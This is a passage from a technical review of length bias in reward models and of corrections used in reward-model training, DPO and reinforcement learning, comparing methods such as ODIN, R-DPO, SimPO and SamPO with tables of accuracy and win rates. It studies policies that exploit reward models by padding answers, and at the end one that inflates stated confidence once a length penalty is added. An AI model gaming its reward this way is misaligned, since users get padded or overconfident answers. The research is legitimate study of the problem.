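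Later research has not settled whether reward models favour or penalise long answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still describes reward models as often scoring long responses highly whether or not they help, but it cites Singhal and colleagues' older finding for this. In mathematics, *CoLD* (2025) proposes a correction for process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately, because redundant phrasing tends to raise their scores. Reward models for maths can therefore favour length too. Neither paper repeats the padding test, so the evidence for a penalty still comes mostly from four models and one kind of problem.

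### Did data curation cause the penalty?

Fein and colleagues, citing the Skywork-Reward-V2 and RewardBench 2 papers, write that the developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove the preference for verbose answers. Both papers explain where the data came from, but neither describes selecting or relabelling pairs by length.

Liu and colleagues started with 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, human annotators judged pairs according to detailed guidelines, looking up facts with a search engine and having a language model run any code. Language models then labelled further pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Over eight rounds, the developers trained a reward model on the results and collected more pairs like the ones it got wrong. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens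 of millions of pairs without human help.

This process could have unintentionally changed the models' preference for length. Language models drafted a separate guideline for each pair, and some of those guidelines may have favoured brevity. The annotators also prioritised questions with objective answers, where correctness matters more than presentation. But the experiments on the pipeline measure benchmark scores and agreement with human judgements, and none isolates the effect on length preference. For example, the full human protocol raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 74.2, but that gain doesn't show whether the reward model's preference for long answers weakened.

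AllenAI-Llama-8B is an even weaker example of deliberate length control. Malik and colleagues trained it on about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged and 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork project. They mention debiased data only as something other researchers have tried. Yet this model lost the most accuracy when the correct answer was padded.

The penalty could also be a by-product of training on correctness. The incorrect GSM8K solutions in the padding test were 13 words longer on average than the correct ones. If wrong maths solutions in the training data also tend to be longer, a reward model could learn to penalise length in maths even though nobody tried to correct a length bias. The near-zero correlations on ordinary GSM8K answers count against a strong effect of this kind, but they don't rule out a penalty on very long solutions.

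The 80,000-pair Skywork collection is another possible source, since Liu and colleagues used a version of it to start their pipeline. All four newer models therefore share some training data.

Researchers have already trained the models needed to test these explanations. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the GPT-4o pairs alone, on the Skywork pairs alone, and on both. Running the padding test on all three would show whether the penalty comes from the Skywork data. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on unfiltered, filtered and relabelled versions of their data, so the same test could show whether curation changed the sign of the padding effect.

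## What do length corrections in reward-model training do?

Papers that propose a length correction usually train the same reward model with and without it, which gives clearer evidence than comparing finished reward models from different developers. Most of these corrections bring the correlation between reward and length close to zero. They reduce accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to nine percentage points. One method, balancing the training data, has produced policies that write much less than the model they started from, though this did not always make them worse. The results from 2023 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest because they come from small, outdated models, but newer papers still use those methods as baselines.

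### Balancing the training pairs

The simplest correction changes only which preference pairs the reward model is trained on. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length between the preferred and the rejected answer, in steps of 10 tokens. If the preferred answer were about 20 tokens longer in 500 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 400, they would discard 100 of the 500 at random. Once each group is the same size as the group with the opposite length difference, length no longer helps predict which answer was preferred.

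| Dataset | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% | 55.7% |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% | 63.1% |

These correlations are within-prompt, so their sign matters for training. On WebGPT and Stack, the correlation turned slightly negative. On RLCD it hardly changed, yet accuracy fell by 7 points. The balanced WebGPT reward model was less accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

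Bu and colleagues later balanced WebGPT in the same way but started from a different language model. Their correlation fell from 0.51 to −0.11, again reversing slightly. But accuracy fell only from 62.2% to 59.1%, which suggests that much of the earlier drop came from the particular model or training run.

The effect on the policy also varied. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 203 before reinforcement learning and 257 with the uncorrected reward model. Simulated judges preferred its answers to those of the uncorrected policy 57% of the time. Singhal and colleagues capped answers at about 256 tokens, and the uncorrected policy must have hit that limit on nearly every question, so the shorter answers may have won partly because they were complete. On RLCD, the balanced policy wrote 82 tokens instead of 94 and won only 44%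 of the time.

Singhal and colleagues also tried changing the data without targeting length. To train the reward model to favor relevant answers, they added pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a good answer to a different question. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation between reward and length to 0.35 and left accuracy at 62.5%. The resulting policy wrote 139 tokens instead of 230 and did about as well, winning 49% of comparisons. Removing much of the extra length therefore caused no measured loss and didn't require reducing the correlation to zero.

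### Separating length from quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, left the data alone and changed the reward model. An ordinary reward model has one reward head. Theirs has two, which share the same activation h. One produces a quality score q and the other a length score l. Training combines three requirements:

1. The sum q + l must predict the preference labels, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
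2. The length score should correlate with length and the quality score should not. The loss for this is |ρ(q, L)| − ρ(l, L), where L is the number of tokens and ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation.
3. The weights of the two heads should be orthogonal, so that they read different directions in h.

During reinforcement learning, the developer discards the length head's score, l, and uses only the quality head's score, q. The length head captures the part of the reward that length explains, so that the quality head can capture the rest. A quality head with all its weights at zero would also satisfy the second and third requirements, so the researchers fix the size of the weights to prevent this.

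ODIN calculates the correlation over a training batch that mixes prompts, so it aims for zero correlation across the batch as a whole rather than within each prompt.

The original test used 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and rated. The correction brought the pooled correlation to −0.03 and lowered overall accuracy from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% when people had preferred the longer answer, but rose from 39.3% to 45.4% when they had preferred the shorter one.

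The researchers trained many policies with different settings and compared the best ones at each average length. GPT-4 rated the ODIN policies above the others at every length from 210 tokens up, and eight college students also preferred them at three matched lengths. Matching lengths keeps a policy from winning just by being verbose, but it can't show whether a correction makes answers too short. The policies chosen for further benchmarks wrote answers of 230 to 260 tokens, a little longer than the starting model's 220, so there is no sign of terseness.

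Other researchers have had mixed results with ODIN. In Bu and colleagues' version, accuracy on WebGPT fell from 62.2% to 57.9%, a much larger loss than in the original paper. This could be because WebGPT is a harder dataset for ODIN, since uncorrected reward models learn little from it besides length. The training settings could also explain the loss, because Bu and colleagues used the same settings for every method, whereas Chen and colleagues had tuned the learning rate for ODIN.

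### Letting the prompt decide

Bu and colleagues think that both methods fail because they treat length in the same way on every prompt. Their adaptive method keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third, which reads only the prompt and produces a weight p. The final score is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) · l(x, y)

Suppose the length score l rises by 1 for every 100 tokens. A prompt that asks for a full explanation might get a weight of 0.4, so 100 extra tokens would add 0.4 to the reward. A request for a single fact might get a weight of zero, so extra tokens would add nothing.

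The third head learns the weight from the preference labels, as the rest of the reward model does, with no separate labels for which prompts call for detail. In effect, it is trained to match the annotators' own preference for length on each prompt. If annotators reward padding on certain kinds of prompt, the method will learn to reward it there too.

The table shows how the four reward models did on WebGPT. The last two columns give accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and on pairs where they preferred the shorter one.

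| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy, longer answer won | Accuracy, shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 81% | 36% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 56% | 63% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 55% | 61% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 70% | 53% |

Bu and colleagues label pairs "length-sensitive" or "length-neutral" based only on which answer won. A long answer can win on a simple question because the short one was wrong, so the labels don't reliably indicate whether a prompt needs detail. The table shows that the adaptive method balances the two groups better, but it doesn't show that the third head detects prompts that need detail.

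A second experiment comes closer to testing this. The researchers took questions from four categories, including baking and legal advice, lengthened one answer in each pair and shortened the other, then measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. The adaptive model's sensitivity to length followed the human pattern across categories better than ODIN's did. However, four categories is a small sample, and the measure is an absolute value, so it can't distinguish a reward model that penalises length from one that favours it equally strongly.

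The adaptive method's gain in accuracy over the uncorrected reward model is also inconsistent. It held on WebGPT and on dialogue data from Anthropic, where accuracy rose from 63.4% to 65.1%. On Stack, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 59.1%. It also fell slightly on WebGPT when training started from either of two other language models. The adaptive method still beat balancing and ODIN in all five settings.

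Bu and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward model with PPO. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the uncorrected reward model. That policy's answers averaged 261 tokens. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Policy | Average tokens | Won–lost, all prompts | Won–lost, longer answer had won | Won–lost, shorter answer had won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 198 | 16%–50% | 12%–52% | 20%–48% |
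| Balanced data | 125 | 25%–45% | 20%–56% | 30%–34% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28%–31% | 26%–40% | 30%–22% |
| Adaptive | 228 | 37%–28% | 40%–30% | 34%–26% |

The balanced policy is the clearest example of a length correction that went too far. It wrote less than half as much as the uncorrected policy, and it lost mostly on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer. An inaccurate reward model probably doesn't explain the losses, because ODIN's reward model was even less accurate and the policy trained on it won almost as often as it lost. GPT-4o's judgments may be biased towards long answers, which would exaggerate the balanced policy's losses. But that bias can't explain the adaptive policy's lead, since its answers were shorter than the uncorrected policy's.

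The comparison probably used only 100 prompts, since all the figures for the two groups of prompts are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 in each. With that many prompts, two equally good policies would show a gap at least as large as the adaptive method's 37-to-28 lead about one time in three, and one at least as large as balancing's 45-to-25 loss about one time in forty. The evidence that balancing hurt the policy is therefore stronger than the evidence that the adaptive method improved it.

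### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang and colleagues subtract a curve from a finished reward model's scores, and they estimate that curve one length at a time. At 800 characters, for example, they take the one-third of scored responses closest to that length. They fit a straight line to those responses' scores, giving more weight to the responses nearest 800, and use the line's value at 800 as the height of the curve there. They then refit the curve several times with less weight on responses whose scores lie far from it, so that a few unusual scores don't distort it.

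A setting called gamma, γ, controls how much of the curve they remove:

corrected lead of A over B = original lead − γ · [curve(length of A) − curve(length of B)]

In the main experiments, the correction strength γ was 1, which removes the whole fitted effect. Across 33 reward models, this correction reduced the average size of the correlation with length from 0.29 to 0.02 and raised the average score on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, by 2.9 points.

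The best value on RewardBench, however, was 1.4, which is high enough to make the reward favour shorter answers. This improves the score because the shorter answer is correct in 60% of RewardBench's pairs, and in 90% of those in its hardest chat category. A developer who chose γ by its RewardBench score would therefore overcorrect for any use in which people more often want the longer answer. Image models could similarly score well on the VQA-CP benchmark by guessing rare answers. Huang and colleagues explain why a higher value scores better on RewardBench and present γ as adjustable to the task.

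They also used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO, with two language models and two reward models. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 10 points in all four combinations and shortened the answers by 15 to 24%. The policies did not become terse. Those based on Llama-3-8B gave answers about 5% shorter than the model gave before DPO, and those based on Gemma-2-9B gave longer ones.

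Still, these experiments don't show whether γ = 1 is the right amount of correction for readers. The sweep stopped at 1, and the win rates were length-controlled. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, length-controlled win rates scored concise answers higher than people did. The curve is also pooled across prompts, so it can overcorrect within prompts, as it did in Lamparth and colleagues' later test.

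Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit the curve during training. They first train an ordinary reward model for about half of the available steps, so that it picks up the usual length bias. Next they hold it fixed and train a tiny network, with about 6,400 adjustable numbers, to predict the reward from length alone. In the last stage they switch between training the reward model and training the tiny network every eight steps. The reward model learns to predict preferences without its rewards correlating with the curve, and the tiny network refits the curve to whatever length bias remains.

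The curve in their example rises steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes dips, so a single slope fitted to short answers would overcorrect long ones.

Zhao and colleagues trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, where people preferred the longer answer in 58% of test pairs. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, length correction lowered accuracy on those pairs from 80.7% to 73.6% and raised it on the other pairs from 56.9% to 65.7%. Overall accuracy barely changed with Qwen, from 70.1% to 69.8%, and rose by about a point with Gemma-2-9B. In the same tests, ODIN lost no accuracy with Qwen and gained 1.4 points with Gemma, so it doesn't always reduce accuracy as much as it did in Bu and colleagues' experiments.

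The policy results are the best evidence so far that a strong length correction need not remove useful detail. The table gives win rates on Qwen2.5-7B, unadjusted for length, from GPT-4's comparisons of each policy's answers with those of the starting model. GRPO is similar to PPO but scores several answers to a prompt against one another, and SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference policy.

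| Method | Win rate, uncorrected reward | Win rate, corrected reward | Characters, uncorrected | Characters, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 73.8% | 76.4% | 638 | 543 |
| DPO | 61.7% | 67.3% | 1,089 | 757 |
| SimPO | 58.7% | 58.8% | 711 | 549 |
| GRPO | 72.7% | 75.9% | 1,285 | 999 |

In each case the answers became shorter and the win rate held steady or rose, even though GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour longer answers. No people judged these answers, so the result depends on GPT-4 alone.

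The benefit of the curved shape is less certain. In the best-of-8 test, replacing the tiny network with a straight line lowered the win rate only from 76.4% to 75.3%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the training procedure. A polynomial curve gave 71.5%, worse than no correction at all, which suggests that a badly fitted curve can do more harm than the bias.

### Rewriting the answers

Kim and colleagues train on answers rewritten to change either the length or the content. They aim for a reward whose derivative is about zero with respect to length and nonzero with respect to content.

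Their length test can't detect overshoot, because it uses only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. They call the result length-controlled accuracy, but it has little in common with the length-controlled win rate. A matching test on pairs where people preferred the longer answer would show how much accuracy the correction loses there, but the paper doesn't report one.

On RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, the reward model that rose from 25% to 49% on the length test averaged 48.6% before the correction and 50.6% after it. Its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1% on chat and rose from 33.4% to 52.9% on safety. The simplest reading is that the uncorrected model mostly followed length, which helped on chat and hurt on safety, and that the correction left it with little other signal, so its scores were close to chance.

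Training with the corrected reward still made answers much shorter. The resulting PPO policy's answers were 45% shorter than those of the policy trained with the uncorrected reward, and 46% shorter than those of the model before PPO. It also won 32.6% of comparisons with Llama-2-7B-chat, up from 28.5% with the uncorrected reward. A reward that was indifferent to length would not directly favour such short answers. The corrected reward may have penalised repetition, or it may have penalised length in the policy's own answers in a way that didn't show up on the test pairs. The higher win rate suggests that the cuts did little harm here, at least according to the automatic judge.

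Kim and colleagues' own version of ODIN did much worse, producing a policy that won only 11.3% of comparisons, less than half the rate of the model before PPO. Brevity can't explain this, because the policy from Kim and colleagues' method wrote answers of nearly the same length and won almost three times as often. The cause is more likely a poor re-implementation, or a base model too weak for ODIN, than a flaw in the idea of separate heads.

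### What each method takes as its target

Most of these methods aim for zero, but they mean different things by it.

| Method | What it aims for |
|---|---|
| Balanced data | The longer answer wins half the time at every difference in length |
| ODIN | No correlation between quality score and length across a mixed batch of prompts |
| Adaptive | Whatever preference for length the annotators showed on similar prompts |
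| Fitted curve, γ = 1 | No relationship between score and length across all prompts |
| Nonlinear fitting | No correlation between the reward and a learned curve of length, across a mixed batch |
| Rewritten answers | No effect of length when the content stays the same |

Zero correlation between reward and length is not a natural target for every kind of preference. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness labels without any correction and found a within-prompt correlation of about −0.3, perhaps because a refusal is both short and harmless. Forcing that correlation to zero would reward longer answers to dangerous requests. Zhao and colleagues doubt that the right correlation is exactly zero for helpfulness, since people often ask for detail.

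The published accuracies also let us compare reward models with a different target, the rate at which people prefer the longer answer. A reward model picks the longer answer when it is right about a pair where people preferred the longer answer, or wrong about a pair where they preferred the shorter one. In the OpenAssistant data, people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. ODIN picks the longer answer in 82.4% of those pairs and 54.6% of the rest, which is about 73% of all pairs (0.66 × 82.4% + 0.34 × 54.6%). The table applies the same calculation to the other studies, using Singhal and colleagues' figure of 55.7% for WebGPT.

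| Test data and base model | People | Uncorrected | Balanced data | ODIN | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, Vicuna-7B | 66% | 78% | – | 73% | – |
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | 56% | 73% | 48% | 48% | 59% (adaptive) |
| Anthropic dialogue, Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 65% | – | 63% | 57% (nonlinear) |
| Anthropic dialogue, Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 69% | – | 63% | 54% (nonlinear) |

ODIN stays above the human rate on three rows and falls below it on WebGPT. On OpenAssistant it still picks the longer answer more often than people do, even though its pooled correlation is −0.03. This can happen if prompts that attract long answers also tend to get lower scores, which offsets the within-prompt preference for length in the pooled correlation.

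A reward model that prefers the longer answer somewhat less often than people do isn't necessarily penalising length. It may just be inaccurate, since random errors pull the rate from the human 58% towards 50%. Random errors can't push the rate below 50%, so the two results of 48% on WebGPT are stronger evidence of a penalty, although the gap is small. The human rate may also include some of the annotators' own bias towards length. If so, the right rate is below 58%, and the nonlinear method's 54% on Gemma could be closer to it than the human rate is.

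## Do length terms in DPO make models too terse?

Length terms in DPO usually don't make models too terse. Plain DPO tends to make answers much longer, and most length terms only undo part of that growth. The clearest exception is a small model that wrote replies of about 15 tokens after training with SimPO. Two results for an explicit length penalty also suggest a mild overcorrection. Most of this evidence comes from automatic judges and from models released in 2024 or earlier.

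### Why the loss can depend on length

For a prompt with a winning response w and a losing response l, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β log[π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log[π(l) / π₀(l)])

where π(w) and π₀(w) are the probabilities of w under the policy and the reference policy. The loss falls when training raises the winner's probability, relative to the reference policy, by more than the loser's.

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each log ratio is a sum with one term per token:

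log[π(y) / π₀(y)] = Σ log[π(token) / π₀(token)]

Suppose training has made every token about 2% more likely, so that each token's log-ratio is about 0.02. A 300-token winner then has a sum of 6 and a 100-token loser a sum of 2. At β = 0.1 the winner's reward is 0.4 higher, even though the policy has changed equally for the tokens in both responses. If the short response had won, its reward would be 0.4 lower than the loser's. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of long winners and underestimates that of short ones, which adds to any length bias in the labels.

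The direction of the effect is less certain than this suggests. DPO can lower the probability of both responses, and then the longer one has the lower sum of token log-ratios. A pair's weight in training also falls as the preferred response's lead grows, so a long preferred response loses influence on the policy sooner. But a long response contributes more token terms to each update.

Lu and colleagues tested the effect on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that language models wrote and a GPT model ranked. They drew two sets of 27,000 pairs, one in which the winner was always longer and one in which it was always shorter, and trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, separately on each. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 49.7% before DPO, 51.0% after training on long winners and 40.6% after training on short ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions,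 the score fell from 37% to 6% after training on short winners. When they changed the loss to compare equal numbers of tokens, training on the same short winners gave 49.7% on average and 34% on IFEval.

These accuracy scores don't show whether the damaged model's answers were terse or broken in some other way. But they suggest a risk in correcting a length bias by adding many pairs in which the shorter answer wins, since plain DPO can handle such data badly.

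### Charging for each token

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract a price α for every token from the reward. Their method, which later papers call R-DPO, starts from the objective

maximise: average of [r(x, y) − α|y|] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where |y| is the response's length in tokens. The solution has the same form as before, with r − α|y| in place of r:

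π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) · exp(−α|y| / β) / Z(x)

The ideal policy is therefore the ordinary one multiplied by exp(−α|y| / β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives β log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + α|y|, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the R-DPO loss:

−log σ(β log[π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log[π(l) / π₀(l)] + α(|w| − |l|))

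The last term has a plus sign, even though it acts as a penalty, because it represents the part of the win that the loss attributes to length. If α is 0.01 and the winner is 100 tokens longer, the term equals 1, which gives the winner a 73% predicted chance of winning before the policy has changed. The policy therefore has less to learn from that pair than from one in which the shorter response won.

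In the running example, the labels imply a slope of 0.5 per 100 tokens, and the target is 0.2. An α of 0.003 reaches the target, 0.005 removes the slope entirely, and 0.01 reverses it to −0.5.

How much such an error changes the policy depends on β. With α at 0.01 and β at 0.05, ten extra tokens multiply a response's odds by exp(−0.01 × 10 / 0.05) = exp(−2), or about 0.14. With β at 0.5, the same effect takes a hundred extra tokens. The formula divides the rest of the reward by β too, so lowering β moves the policy further without changing the balance between length and quality. An α that is too high may therefore do little visible harm until someone lowers β.

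Researchers have used very different values of α/β. In Park and colleagues' dialogue experiments, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.2 per token. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, tuned R-DPO as a baseline, and the lowest ratio they tried was 0.5, at which ten extra tokens would multiply the odds by 0.007. Yet the raw win rates of their R-DPO and DPO models were within about a point of each other for all four starting models. Real training evidently stops far short of the ideal policy, so the formula is more useful for comparing the strength of two settings than for predicting how long the answers will be.

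### What the length penalty did

Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's dialogue data and on TL;DR, a collection of short summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76 for dialogue and 38 against 35 for summaries. Plain DPO still produced responses about twice as long as those in the data. With the length penalty, responses were only slightly longer than those of the model before DPO.

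GPT-4 then compared 256 responses from each policy with the responses people had preferred. On dialogue, the penalty raised the win rate slightly. On TL;DR with β at 0.05, the win rate fell from about 56% to about 45% with the weaker penalty and 44% with the stronger one. Park and colleagues describe the decrease as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues, who re-examined the results, estimate that it is significant.

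A simple calculation supports the second reading. With 256 responses per policy, a gap of 11 points is about 2.5 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in 80 comparisons. However, the study compared penalised and unpenalised policies 12 times, and both drops are measured against the same unpenalised run. If that run went unusually well, it would explain both drops. GPT-4's bias towards longer responses could also exaggerate the loss. The penalty probably did some harm here, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment with several training runs.

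Park and colleagues found their largest gains, of nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, when they compared penalised policies trained with a low β to unpenalised ones with β at 0.5. They matched these two groups because their responses were similar in length. The comparison shows that a developer who wants shorter answers does better with a length penalty than by using a higher β to keep the policy close to the reference, but not that adding a penalty improves a run when β stays the same.

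One dialogue experiment does show such an improvement. With β at 0.1, plain DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), and its win rate peaked at that point. The penalised run kept improving for two epochs. It finished with a higher win rate than the plain run and answers almost half as long.

The penalty did not remove the implicit reward's dependence on length. Park and colleagues calculated this reward for responses from the preference data and for the policy's own responses. In the preference data, the reward was only weakly related to length, and with a strong penalty longer responses scored lower. Among the policy's own responses, length still explained 19 to 37% of the variance in the reward in 11 of the 12 penalised settings, by Lamparth and colleagues' count. A developer who audited the strongly penalised reward only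 on the preference data would therefore miss its strong length bias on the policy's own responses.

Some of this remaining dependence would appear in any policy that differs from its reference. A policy usually gives the tokens it samples a higher probability than the reference policy does, so the log ratio is positive on average and its sum tends to grow with the answer's length. The variance figures therefore don't prove that the policy still writes too much. They matter more to a developer who uses the implicit reward to rank responses. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with beam search, a decoding method that looks for high-probability responses, in which a DPO policy's summaries became far longer once the search tracked more than five candidates.

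### Averaging instead of adding

SimPO replaces the sum with an average and drops the reference policy. Its loss is

−log σ((β/|w|) log π(w) − (β/|l|) log π(l) − γ)

where γ is a margin by which the winner should lead. If the winner's tokens have an average log probability of −0.8 and the loser's −1.0, then at β = 2.5 the winner leads by 0.5 before subtracting γ, whatever the two lengths are.

The averaging matters a great deal without a reference policy, because a longer response has more token probabilities to multiply and so a lower total probability. Without averaging, a long preferred response can only score higher than a short rejected one if training inflates the probabilities of its tokens. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, their Mistral-7B model produced long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

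SimPO did not make the models in its paper terse. In three of four settings, their answers were longer than those of DPO models, by up to 26%. A version based on Gemma-2-9B wrote answers averaging 1,833 characters, up from 1,571 before training, and rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. Users there may favour longer answers, but their votes are at least human judgements.

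Lu and colleagues, who developed SamPO, trained Pythia-2.8B on the same two kinds of data as Park and colleagues and found the opposite. In their table, GPT-4 compares each policy with the model before preference training.

| Method | Dialogue, tokens | Dialogue, win rate | Summaries, tokens | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 250 | 74.5% | 54 | 61.0% |
| R-DPO | 246 | 69.0% | 47 | 58.1% |
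| SimPO | 15 | 78.9% | 32 | 33.3% |
| SamPO | 113 | 82.8% | 70 | 65.7% |

SimPO's dialogue replies were less than a fifth as long as the responses people had preferred. In one case the preferred response was "I'll give you the links." and SimPO's was "Sure!" Lu and colleagues judged that many such replies left out necessary content. Yet SimPO won 79% of its dialogue comparisons, more than DPO did, so a developer who looked only at the win rate would have missed the problem. On summaries, where leaving out a key fact is easier to notice, SimPO lost two thirds of its comparisons, and some of its summaries were ungrammatical.

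Short replies can do well on this dialogue data. The model trained with a mixture of DPO and ordinary training on the winning responses had the best win rate, 86%, and its replies averaged 41 tokens.

Averaging could contribute to such short replies. Each token in a 15-token winner has a weight of 1/15 in the average, compared with 1/150 in a 150-token winner, so each token of the short one has ten times as much influence on training. A stock reply such as "Sure!" can also have a high average probability, and SimPO has no explicit penalty for diverging from the reference policy. Poor tuning is another possible cause, since Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate differed between methods and greatly affected the results.

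### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

SamPO keeps the reference policy and the sums but gives both sums the same number of terms. It takes m, the length of the shorter response, and draws m tokens at random from each response. The loss is

−log σ(β Σ log[π(token) / π₀(token)] over m tokens of w − β Σ log[π(token) / π₀(token)] over m tokens of l)

In the example with 300 and 100 tokens, both sums now have 100 terms and equal 2, so neither response leads.

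Lu and colleagues also used UltraFeedback to compare the methods on two larger models. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, and are not adjusted for length.

| Method | Tulu 2 13B, tokens | Tulu 2 13B, win rate | Llama 3 8B, tokens | Llama 3 8B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 262 | 5.1% | 421 | 22.6% |
| DPO | 372 | 10.7% | 422 | 23.3% |
| R-DPO | 250 | 7.5% | 377 | 24.0% |
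| SimPO | 336 | 5.2% | 375 | 26.8% |
| SamPO | 339 | 11.8% | 375 | 29.0% |

With Llama 3, all three length-aware methods shortened answers by about 11% and won more often than DPO, so the text they cut apparently added little. With Tulu 2, only R-DPO made answers shorter than before training, and it won less often than DPO. Its length-controlled win rate also fell, from 15.0% to 13.4%. That measure tended to overrate concise answers in Hu and colleagues' comparison with human judgements, so the judge's bias toward longer answers is unlikely to explain the whole loss. This looks like a mild overcorrection that a weaker penalty might have avoided. Lamparth and colleagues mention a similar result from an independent test on Llama-2-70B, where R-DPO shortened answers while the length-controlled win rate stayed flat or fell.

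SamPO shows no sign of terseness in either table, and its summaries were even longer than DPO's. Lu and colleagues also trained a 72-billion-parameter model and had 30 annotators mark its answers as acceptable or incorrect. They marked 78.2% of answers acceptable with SamPO and 72.0% with DPO. The largest gain was in logical reasoning, from 73.3% to 83.6%.

### Two later variants

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces LD-DPO, which rewrites the likelihoods in the DPO loss to separate a preference for verbosity from other preferences. It shortened answers by 10 to 40% and improved performance, especially in reasoning. Whether a cut of that size is too large depends on how much length DPO has added. DPO lengthened Tulu 2's answers by 42%. Cutting those answers by 10% would leave them 28% longer than before DPO, while cutting them by 40% would leave them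 15% shorter.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, start from SimPO and replace its fixed margin with one that varies between pairs. Their method, LMPO, calculates the winner's lead as

d = (β/|w|) log π(w) − (β/|l|) log π(l) − λM

and minimises log(1 + h · exp(−d)), where h is a constant and λ sets the strength of the margin. M is a standardised version of

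m = (1 − p(w)) · (1 − (p(w) − p(l))⁵)

and p(y) is the exponential of the response's average log probability multiplied by (|w| + |l|) / (2|y|). That last factor brings in length. Suppose both responses have an average log probability of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 300. If the short response won, m is 0.87. If the long one won, m is 0.48. The short winner needs a larger lead, so its pair gets more weight in training, much as in R-DPO.

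With Mistral-7B, raising λ from 0.05 to 1 shortened answers from 1,751 to 1,351 characters. The raw win rate barely changed, from 14.6% to 14.9%, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 16.1% to 20.9%. The steady raw win rate is the better evidence that readers lost little, because automatic judges tend to rate longer answers higher. Even the setting that produced the shortest answers left them 25% longer than before preference training.

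But LMPO doesn't always shorten answers. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, Llama-3-8B wrote 1,114 tokens when trained with LMPO and 877 when trained with SimPO. Removing the length factor from p reduced LMPO's output to 843 tokens and lowered its win rate from 30.1% to 27.9%. Li and colleagues suspect that a tokenizer fault, which sometimes duplicates the marker at the start of a text, inflated the length.

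### Losses that chat benchmarks can miss

A penalty might also shorten the working a model needs to solve a problem. In Meng and colleagues' tests on the GSM8K maths problems, R-DPO scored 3 to 6 points below DPO for three of four starting models and slightly above it for the fourth. Shorter working could explain the lower scores, but plain DPO had already reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 68.7% to 49.8%, so most of that model's loss did not come from a length term. SimPO scored well below DPO for two models and slightly above it for the other two. Li and colleagues also name GSM8K as a weakness of LMPO.

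Lamparth and colleagues classify SimPO, SamPO and LMPO as undetermined, because the published results don't separate the effect of correcting length from that of other changes. SimPO, for example, differs from DPO in its averaging, its margin and its lack of a reference policy.

Zhao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the DPO loss unchanged. They replaced the human labels on 8,000 preference pairs with labels from a reward model, once with a length correction to the reward model and once without. They ran DPO with the same settings both times, so only the labels differed. The labels from the corrected reward model led to the shorter answers and higher win rate reported above for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B.

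## What else changes when reinforcement learning penalises length?

A length penalty in reinforcement learning can make a model's answers less accurate as well as shorter. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a penalty shortened answers by 17% and lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose slightly. They present this as bias substitution, in which the policy exploits confidence once length no longer raises the reward. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the loss of accuracy.

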